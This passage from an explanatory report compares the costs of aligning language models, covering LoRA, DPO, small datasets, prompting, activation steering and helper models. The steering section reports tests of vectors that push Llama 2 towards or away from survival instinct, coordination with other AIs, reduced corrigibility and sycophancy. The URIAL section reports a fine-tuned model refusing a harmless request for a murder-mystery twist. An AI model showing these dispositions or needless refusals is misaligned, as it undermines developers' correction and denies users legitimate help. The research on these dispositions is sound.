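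PPO was also complex, unstable and sensitive to its settings, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). The technical survey lists seven settings that affect one another, including the strength of the drift penalty and the length of the answers. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes how rescaling the reward model's scores, which is meant to steady the training, can cause problems of its own. It keeps the adjustments equally large throughout, and the model gradually got worse late in the run.

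A single successful run, however, could be very cheap. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed for such methods, PPO reached its best results in under two hours on eight A100s, which is less than $24 at $1.50 per chip-hour. A small group's main costs were failed attempts, staff who could diagnose them, and human labels. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) also lists the expense of red teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour.

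A developer also has to repeat the process for every new pretrained model, although it may be able to reuse some of the human data. It may have to repeat it for the same model too. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *COPR*, complained that RLHF requires "full retraining" whenever new questions or feedback arrive. They meant repeating RLHF rather than pretraining, and for InstructGPT, RLHF took less than a fiftieth of the computation of pretraining. Their method trains on each new set of preferences while replaying 1 per cent of the old data, and penalises the model for moving away from what it learned earlier.

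Later algorithms removed some of the burden. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO drops the critic by comparing several answers to the same prompt, and it needs only two models where a simple rule can check the answers, as in mathematics. The model still has to write all those answers, which takes computation. As late as June 2026, *PS-PPO* (2026) said its savings in memory and computation could make such training more accessible to academic groups.

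Fine-tuning cost thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which was enough to create a need for cheaper methods. The two most widely used methods from this period were low-rank adaptation, which reduces the memory required, and direct preference optimisation, which makes the training process simpler.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training only a small number of added parameters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method because storing and running a separate fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 for each task would have been too expensive. The paper compared the method with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

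Take one of the tables of numbers in a model, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It has 16.8 million weights. LoRA works as follows:

1. The training program freezes W, so its weights never change.
2. It creates two thin matrices, A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The number 8 is the rank. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros.
3. The model now uses **W + BA** wherever it used W. (In practice a constant also scales BA.) A squeezes the incoming list of 4,096 numbers down to 8, B expands those 8 back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to what W produces. Since B starts at zero, the model at first behaves exactly as before.
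4. Training adjusts only A and B. Together they have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent of the number in W.
5. Afterwards, the developer can multiply B by A and add the product to W, which leaves a model of the original size and speed, or can keep the pair as a separate small file called an adapter.

LoRA needs so few weights because the product BA can change W in at most eight independent directions. This is usually enough because fine-tuning usually requires a fairly simple change.

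Memory use falls because the program needs gradients and running averages only for A and B, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. For GPT-3, *LoRA* reported 10,000 times fewer trained parameters but only a threefold cut in memory, because the frozen weights must stay in memory and, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes. *Efficient RLHF* measured 68 gigabytes for PPO with LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter model, down from its estimate of 220, so the whole procedure fitted on one 80-gigabyte chip. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* similarly loaded one full model and represented the other three as adapters.

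Storage needs fall much further. An adapter with a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters has 17.5 million, which take up about 35 megabytes at two bytes each, so a developer could keep 10,000 adapters in the space of one full copy of the model.

Computation falls much less, because every token still has to pass through the full model. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, counts the steps for a square matrix of width N. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token, N² for the forward pass and 2N² for the backward pass. LoRA skips the half of the backward pass that calculates the change to the weights and does a small calculation on A and B instead, for a total of 2N² + 6NR, where R is the rank. For the matrix above, that is 33.8 million steps instead of 50.3 million, or 67 per cent. Under the six-operation rule, LoRA cuts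 the operations per parameter from six to slightly more than four. It does not reduce the computation needed to generate answers in reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and ranks from 1 to 512. It searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in every case, since a poor choice could make either method look bad. LoRA needed a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and with that rate it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples.

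LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives a rule of thumb, taken from the documentation of a LoRA service, that there should be at least as many LoRA weights as tokens in the training answers. Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers come to fewer than 40,000 tokens, so by that rule even the single rank-8 adapter above would be large enough. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, which makes LoRA a poor substitute for full training there.

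LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each update used a large batch of examples, and when the adapters covered only the attention layers, as *LoRA* had recommended. Adapters on the feed-forward layers did better, even with the same number of trained weights.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because each answer receives a single score, which provides only about one bit of information. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which would provide about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million weights.

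The reasoning should also apply to RLHF, where a reward model also gives one score per answer, but the experiments did not test this. They rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and the supervised tests measured loss rather than the models' behavior. Thinking Machines Lab has an interest in the result because it sells Tinker, the LoRA service whose documentation supplied the rule of thumb. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the experiments, which makes them easier to check.

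*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change a model's weight matrices in structurally different ways. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ internally, and may respond differently to prompts that nobody tested. This matters more for alignment than for mathematics, because developers want good behaviour to extend to situations they did not foresee.

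### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, begins from the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise the average score r while keeping the new model p close to the reference model q. A constant β sets how strongly to penalise drift. This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. The best model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

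**p(y|x) = q(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)**

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each answer and raises it or lowers it according to the score. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But the equation can also be solved for the score:

**r(x, y) = β log [p(y|x) ÷ q(y|x)] + β log Z(x)**

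The reward model's loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting this expression for r into that loss gives the loss for DPO:

**loss = −log σ(β log [p(w|x) ÷ q(w|x)] − β log [p(l|x) ÷ q(l|x)])**

The training program can calculate everything in this formula. It runs the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l through both models, calculates their probabilities, and adjusts p. At the start, p and q are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the loss drops to 0.49 with β at 0.1.

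DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, a critic or new answers generated during training, which leaves two models instead of PPO's four. Developers still have to collect human comparisons, so the cost of labour, possibly the largest part of InstructGPT's alignment cost, stays the same.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported results at least as good as PPO's with almost no hyperparameter tuning. It left open how well the trained models would handle unfamiliar prompts, and whether they would learn to exploit flaws in the preference data, as models trained with RLHF can exploit flaws in a reward model.

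The computation DPO saves over PPO varies. In *AlpacaFarm*, DPO took less than three hours on four A100s, or under 12 chip-hours, compared with an upper limit of 16 for PPO. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) timed one pass through the same preference data and found a wider gap. DPO took about as long as the unlearning method the paper tested, while training the reward model and running PPO each took much longer.

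*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used DPO to make existing models refuse harmful requests more reliably. It estimated that its largest training runs cost about $3 for small models and $20 for large ones at cloud prices. The large models needed 64 chips at a time only because of their memory requirements. These prices cover only the final recipe, and developing it took far more computation.

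### Alpaca, LIMA and small datasets

LoRA and DPO leave the cost of human-written data largely untouched. In 2023, two projects tried to reduce it.

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released *Alpaca*, a version of the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers. They put the total cost at under $600. Most of that went on the examples, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote for less than $500, according to New Atlas. The training took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. In the team's own comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89.

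People soon compared Alpaca's $600 with the millions that large models cost. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023), a survey, gives $4.6 million for GPT-3 and recommends small fine-tuned models to users who cannot afford such sums, citing a version of Alpaca that uses LoRA and can be fine-tuned within hours on one consumer graphics card. This is sensible advice for choosing a model, but the cost comparison is misleading because the $600 excludes what Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA. In *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000*, Willison (2023) estimated that cost at about $82,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model, based on the 82,432 A100-hours in Meta's paper and an assumed price of $1 an hour. Alpaca's $600 is less than 1 per cent of that, a proportion similar to that for InstructGPT's computation.

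Alpaca's data was cheap for a similar reason. OpenAI had already paid people to help teach its models to follow instructions, and Alpaca learned from the output of one of those models. The two were less evenly matched than the score of 90 to 89 suggests. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than OpenAI's model. The team later took down the public demonstration, partly because of hosting costs.

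*LIMA* (May 2023) used far fewer examples. It fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning, and reported competitive results on a wide range of prompts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which still teaches LIMA as a case for quality over quantity, notes that the model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. If each example was 1,000 tokens long and the training went through the set 15 times, the run took about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, an A100 would do that in 13 hours, for about $20. Pretraining the model had taken Meta just over a million chip-hours.

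*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposes that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that a few good examples are enough to show it how to answer. Writing such examples takes considerable mental effort, which makes the approach hard to scale, so the labour cost per example rises as the number of examples falls. The model was also less robust than commercial products, and an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer. This weakness matters most for safety, but people judging typical answers would rarely see it.

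*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) argued that the language models many alignment papers use as judges favour answers for their style over their content. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may change style more easily than anything else, so these judges could make the method look better than it is. The objection applies only partly to LIMA, which the study lists among the works that did not rely on such judges alone.

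The more modest claim that alignment datasets contain a lot of redundancy has better support. Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, found that performance rises quickly with the first examples and then levels off. They matched the full dataset's results with a small, high-quality subset, using less than 10 per cent of the data and cutting the cost by more than 90 per cent. Their baseline was the full cost of alignment, so a developer could expect to cut its own alignment bill by roughly the same proportion, provided it could tell which examples to keep before paying people to produce all of them.

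## 2023 to 2025: Changing a model's behaviour without changing its weights

LoRA, DPO and small datasets make fine-tuning cheaper, but the developer still has to train the model, which requires access to its weights. From 2023, researchers also tried to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. They put instructions and examples in the prompt, altered the model's internal activations as it ran, or used a smaller model to help produce the answer. These methods act every time the model answers a query, so they can move part of the cost from training to inference.

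### Prompting an untuned model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues first measured how much fine-tuning changes what a model writes. They took answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and checked how the base model, which has had only pretraining, ranked each token. Over 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions, and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the differences shrank as an answer went on. These figures overstate the similarity somewhat, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already started well.

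If a base model mainly lacks a good start, a prompt might supply one. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt in front of every query. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. One question is about renewable energy, and another is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer to the torture question is a polite refusal that suggests talking to someone. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, and the longer ones have a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary.

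Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 malicious ones. The table gives the average scores. Mistral is an open model from the French company Mistral.

| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
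|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Human judges compared 100 pairs of answers from the Mistral models. They preferred the base model with URIAL in 20 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned model in 9 per cent, and called the rest ties. Fine-tuning had also done some harm. The fine-tuned Mistral model wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL got this right, and the largest Llama 2 Chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

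Safety depended more on the examples. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 1.57 for safety with a plain template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight, but the extra five examples lowered its scores on everything else.

URIAL fell well short of fine-tuning on stronger models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, in which a GPT-4 judge marks answers to questions and follow-ups out of 10. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the GPT-4 that OpenAI released. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the scores were 6.40 and 8.74. URIAL came close to the fine-tuned versions mainly on the first Mistral and the largest Llama 2, both of which had been in the original study. It did worst on the follow-up questions, where GPT-4's base model scored only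 5.04, against 9.03 for the released model. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues tried adding some for two models, which helped one a good deal and the other only slightly.

They also found that part of URIAL's success came from the settings for choosing tokens. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Adding more high-quality examples raised scores further, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30 examples, with scores still below those of the fine-tuned models. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, so these results don't show how safe a prompted base model would be with a determined user. Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing fine-tuning everywhere, and say it may still be necessary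 in areas such as coding, mathematics and agents.

URIAL needs no training, but it adds a 1,011-token prompt to every query. For a question of 100 tokens and an answer of 400, this triples the number of tokens the model processes. Because the prompt never changes, a service can process it once and store the results. Each new token then only has to attend to the stored ones, which takes about 4 × 1,011 × width operations per layer. For the model with 80 layers and a width of 10,200 from the first section, this adds 3.3 billion operations per token to the 200 billion in an ordinary forward pass, an increase of 1.7 per cent.

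### Adding a vector to the activations

A model's activations are the lists of numbers that its layers produce for each token. Activation steering adds a fixed list, called the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer to push the model towards or away from a behaviour.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made their vectors from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The procedure has three steps:

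1. Run the model on the question followed by the letter for the behaviour, and again on the same question followed by the other letter. Record the activations at the letter both times.
2. Subtract the second set from the first, and average the differences over many questions. Everything the two texts share tends to cancel, which leaves a direction associated with the behaviour.
3. When the model answers a user, add a multiple of that average to the activations at every position after the user's prompt.

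With a for the activations at the chosen layer, p for a question, and c⁺ and c⁻ for the two letters, the vector v and the steered activations h′ are

**v = average over all questions of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]**

**h′ = h + αv**

where α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour.

The study covered seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The behaviours included corrigibility (accepting correction from developers), myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4 rated out of 10 how strongly the smaller model's free-form answers showed each behaviour. The table compares steering, at multipliers of −1 and +1, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

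| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unchanged model | Vector added | Fine-tuned against it | Fine-tuned towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 3.66 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 | 1.60 | 6.49 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 | 3.96 | 5.12 |
| Myopic reward | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 | 0.92 | 3.50 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 0.00 | 8.86 |
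| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.34 | 5.34 |

Steering had almost no effect on refusal, and subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs slightly increased that behaviour. Fine-tuning had a stronger effect than steering on most behaviours, especially survival instinct, but steering was better at reducing hallucination and sycophancy. Fine-tuning against hallucination made it worse, possibly because training on single-letter answers does not always carry over to whole answers. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the settings for fine-tuning, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed these gaps.

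They also compared steering with a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model how to behave. On multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A prompt raised this to 0.79, the vector to 0.83, and the two together to 0.93. For myopic reward, the prompt did better than the vector, at 0.81 against 0.66. But with a prompt that encouraged refusal, adding the refusal vector lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.92.

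Steering can also damage a model's general ability. Panickssery and colleagues describe this effect as minimal, based on 570 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test. They reduced each question to two options, and the unsteered model gave the right one an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. Guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half of the model's lead over chance. Some other vectors raised the score by 0.01 or 0.02, which suggests that part of the variation is noise. Larger multipliers visibly degraded the text, so they limited the steering strength.

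Making a steering vector took under five minutes on one chip, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the vector cost under 13 cents and fine-tuning cost about 50. Using the vector takes almost no extra computation, because it adds one number to each entry in a token's list. That is 10,200 additions per token in a model that performs 200 billion other operations per token. The main drawbacks of steering are uneven results and damage to other abilities.

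In 2025 the AI company Anthropic applied the same idea to character traits, calling the results persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer supplies only a description of a trait in ordinary language, and an automatic procedure extracts the activations that go with it. The persona vector is again a difference between two averages. A negative multiplier suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning for another purpose has accidentally changed a model's character. Developers can also monitor a model by checking how far its activations point in a trait's direction. Later work made ten vectors, one for each end of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them by simple arithmetic to control several traits at once.

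### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Until 2025, most studies of steering covered only a few behaviours and used their own tests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them, for example by ignoring the instruction, scores 0 overall.

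| Method | What it does | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Adjusts every weight (smaller model, 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering vector | 0.543 |
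| Difference of averages | Computes a vector much as Panickssery and colleagues did | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Takes a vector from a ready-made dictionary | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers had hoped that each direction would correspond to one concept and work as a steering vector without modification.

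Prompting did best by a wide margin on the larger model, scoring 1.07 compared with at most 0.32 for the difference of averages. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. But the difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, and slightly better than prompting a model to judge. This supports using such vectors for monitoring even where they steer poorly.

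AxBench is weaker evidence about alignment than about steering in general. Many of its concepts are topics or particular words, and getting a model to mention a bridge is a different task from getting it to be honest under pressure. Prompting also had an advantage because Google had already trained these Gemma models to follow instructions, and the low cost of a prompt doesn't include the cost of that post-training.

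Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, raised this objection to the prompting baseline and also argued that Wu and colleagues had been unfair to sparse autoencoders, whose directions are often poorly labelled. They relabelled the directions by checking which ones were active in Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". With the new labels, the autoencoders nearly matched LoRA on AxBench but remained behind prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen discarded directions that seemed unlikely to steer well and then kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, whereas Wu and colleagues had fixed their concepts in advance. Their result shows that some autoencoder directions steer well, but a developer with a particular fault to correct may still find no suitable direction.

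### Help from a second model

Another approach is to train a small model and use it to correct a large one. This can work even when the large model's weights are secret.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, combined three models. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Proxy-tuning compares the scores of a small fine-tuned model with those of the same small model before fine-tuning, and adds the difference to the scores of a large base model:

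**probabilities = softmax(s_large + s_small,tuned − s_small,untuned)**

Suppose the large model gives a true answer a score of 1 and a conspiracy theory a score of 2. Softmax then gives the true answer a probability of 27 per cent. If fine-tuning raised the small model's score for the true answer by 2 and left the other unchanged, adding these changes to the large model's scores gives 3 and 2, and the probability of the true answer rises to 73 per cent. The models must share a vocabulary, but the method needs no access to the large model beyond its scores.

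Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with and without Meta's fine-tuning, to guide the untuned 70-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Small tuned model | Large untuned model | Large model, proxy-tuned | Large model, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics, correct | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
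| Toxic continuations | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Proxy-tuning closed an average of 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model, across tests that included a multiple-choice version of the misleading questions. It closed only about half of the gap in mathematics, but did better than direct tuning on the misleading questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining.

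They also tried the method on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI's service returned scores for only the five most likely tokens, so they tested the method on multiple-choice questions about recent news. With the help of a small model further trained on relevant articles, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

Proxy-tuning runs three models instead of one, which makes it slower to use. It took about 1.5 times as long as a directly tuned model at 70 billion parameters and about 2.4 times as long at 13 billion, where the two helper models together were larger than the main model. In a pilot, putting the models on separate chips removed most of the delay, but used three chips instead of one.

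Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, let the large model finish its answer and then had a smaller model rewrite it. They collected answers from several open models to 27,000 questions, and had GPT-4, the largest Llama 2 Chat and human annotators revise them, for about 50,000 examples in all. Given a question x, an original answer o and a corrected answer c, the small model learns by minimising

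**loss = −log μ(c | o, x)**

where μ is the probability it gives to the corrected answer. It first practises copying answers unchanged, so that it learns to leave good ones alone. Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each, without further training, to the same 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The 7-billion-parameter corrector improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5 per cent and its harmlessness by 26.9 per cent. These percentages are wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons between corrected and original answers. A score of 17.5 per cent could mean that judges preferred the correction in 50 per cent of cases and the original in 32.5 per cent. Ji and colleagues also give two averages for helpfulness across the 11 models, 68.9 and 21.9 per cent. The 68.9 per cent figure matches the average of their tests of empathy and dialogue summaries.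 The 21.9 per cent figure is the better guide to alignment because it matches the helpfulness scores on two sets of safety questions.

The corrector helped models with little safety training most. On one set of harmful questions, it improved the harmlessness of Alpaca, Stanford's cheap 2023 model, by 70.7 per cent. The largest Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already aligned with RLHF, improved in harmlessness by only 4.1 per cent and became 6.6 per cent less helpful. The corrector also made GPT-4 very slightly less truthful. Asking GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers improved its helpfulness more than the corrector did (by 26.6 per cent) but its harmlessness less (by 15.3 per cent).

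Ji and colleagues estimate that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter corrector, and that RLHF takes 22 times. They acknowledge that the corrector adds computation at inference. For the exchange of 100 and 400 tokens above, it reads 500 tokens and writes about 400. Each token takes a tenth of the large model's computation, so the corrector adds about 18 per cent. The user also has to wait for a complete answer before the correction can start. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time instead.

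### When the extra inference costs more than fine-tuning

A developer pays for fine-tuning once, but a method that makes every answer dearer costs more the more people use the model. If the method saves an amount T in training and adds a fraction r to the cost of serving, the saving is gone once

**ordinary serving cost = T ÷ r**

If a method avoids a $1 million fine-tuning run but adds 10 per cent to the cost of every query, the saving is gone once the model has served queries that would otherwise have cost $10 million. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, $10 million pays for 20 billion exchanges of 500 tokens. A service with 10 million users who each ask five or six questions a day would reach that number in about a year.

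The next table applies the formula to a saving of $1 million. The overheads for proxy-tuning come from measured running times, and the others from the rough operation counts above.

| Method | Added to the cost of each answer | Serving cost at which the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Practically nothing | Never, in practice |
| URIAL, with stored results | 1.7% | About $60 million |
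| Aligner, 7 billion parameters correcting 70 billion | 18% | $5.6 million |
| Proxy-tuning, 70 billion parameters | 50% | $2 million |
| Proxy-tuning, 13 billion parameters | 140% | $0.7 million |

Savings can be far smaller than $1 million. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, on four A100s, fully fine-tuning the small model on school mathematics took 2 hours 35 minutes, and fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA took 39 hours 20 minutes. Proxy-tuning therefore saved 147 chip-hours. But it makes answers 50 per cent slower, so the extra running time cancels the saving after work that would otherwise take 294 chip-hours, or less than two and a half days on the five A100s used to run the large model. On a set of trivia questions, the saving would have lasted about four weeks. The LoRA models were also more accurate, scoring 63.0 per cent against 53.9 in mathematics and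 75.3 against 62.7 on trivia.

T should include only the spending that the method avoids. Proxy-tuning still needs a tuned small model, and Aligner needs tens of thousands of corrected answers, so a developer that switches to either still pays some of the training costs and most of the data costs. T grows if the behaviour needs frequent changes. A developer that would otherwise repeat a $1 million run every quarter saves $4 million a year. If the method adds 10 per cent to serving costs, it saves money overall until serving costs reach $40 million a year.

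These methods therefore suit models with few users or rules that change often, as well as people without access to the weights. A developer with heavy traffic can use them temporarily and then move the cost back into training. Ji and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on answers that their 13-billion-parameter corrector had rewritten. The large model's harmlessness improved by 62 per cent and its helpfulness by 8 per cent, and it no longer needed the corrector when answering queries.

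## 2024: The first systematic estimates and their margins of error

Until 2024, most figures for the cost of training large models came from single calculations like Li's or remarks like Altman's. That year, researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University used consistent methods to estimate the costs of dozens of models, and calculated how far off the estimates might be. They published the estimates in the paper by Cottier and colleagues that supplied the first section's four meanings of cost, and in the AI Index, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

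### How the estimates work

Cottier and colleagues started from Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models. They kept the 276 that were published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training computation. From these they selected the 41 models that ranked among the database's top ten by training computation when they were released. They excluded fine-tuned versions of models already listed to avoid counting the same pretraining twice. The list includes some models that are not language models, such as AlphaZero, which plays board games.

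To price the hardware, they collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023. As the first section explained, they add the cost of servers and networking to the price of each chip and assume that the total keeps 72 per cent of its value from one year to the next. A developer rarely starts training on the day a chip goes on sale, so they first work out what the chip is still worth when the run begins:

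**start value = purchase cost × 0.72^(years since the chip became available)**

**hardware cost per chip-hour = start value × 0.32 ÷ 8,760**

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. When a run's start date was unknown, the researchers estimated it by subtracting the length of the run, plus 60 days for testing and writing up, from the model's publication date. If the length was also unknown, they used 33 days, the median in their data.

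The A100, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020, and its share of the server and network brings the cost to about $30,600. If a training run begins 21 months after the chip became available, the hardware is worth 57 per cent of that total, or $17,400, and an hour's use costs 64 cents.

Energy comes on top:

**energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of rated power drawn × overhead × chip-hours**

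Cottier and colleagues used the average industrial electricity price for the year of publication. They assumed that Nvidia's chips draw 75 per cent of their rated power during training and that Google's TPU chips draw 43 per cent. Cooling and power distribution add 10 per cent to power use in the data centres of the largest technology companies and 25 per cent elsewhere. If an A100 and its share of the server are rated at 0.8 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds about 5 cents per chip-hour, bringing the full amortised cost to 69 cents.

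To check the results against cloud prices, the researchers matched each model to a rental price by chip, date and the cloud company its developer had probably used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI. Where they had no exact match, they used the price for the nearest date or a similar chip.

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimated that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the cost doubles about every nine months. Costs calculated from cloud rental prices grew by 2.5 times a year, and the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant. This comparison tests only the prices, because both methods multiply a price by the same estimate of chip-hours, and an error in that estimate would distort both results equally.

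The numbers here are from the latest version of the paper, which has changed slightly, so other figures are also in circulation. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, June 2024), a summary of the first version, reported 45 models, a cloud-price growth rate of 2.6 and a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for amortised cost. The later interval is narrower only because it is a 90 per cent interval.

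On average, the chips account for 44 per cent of the amortised cost of a final training run, the rest of the server for 29 per cent, networking for 17 per cent and energy for 9 per cent. This breakdown excludes staff because Cottier and colleagues estimated staff pay only for the whole development of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost of these models, hardware 47 to 64 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

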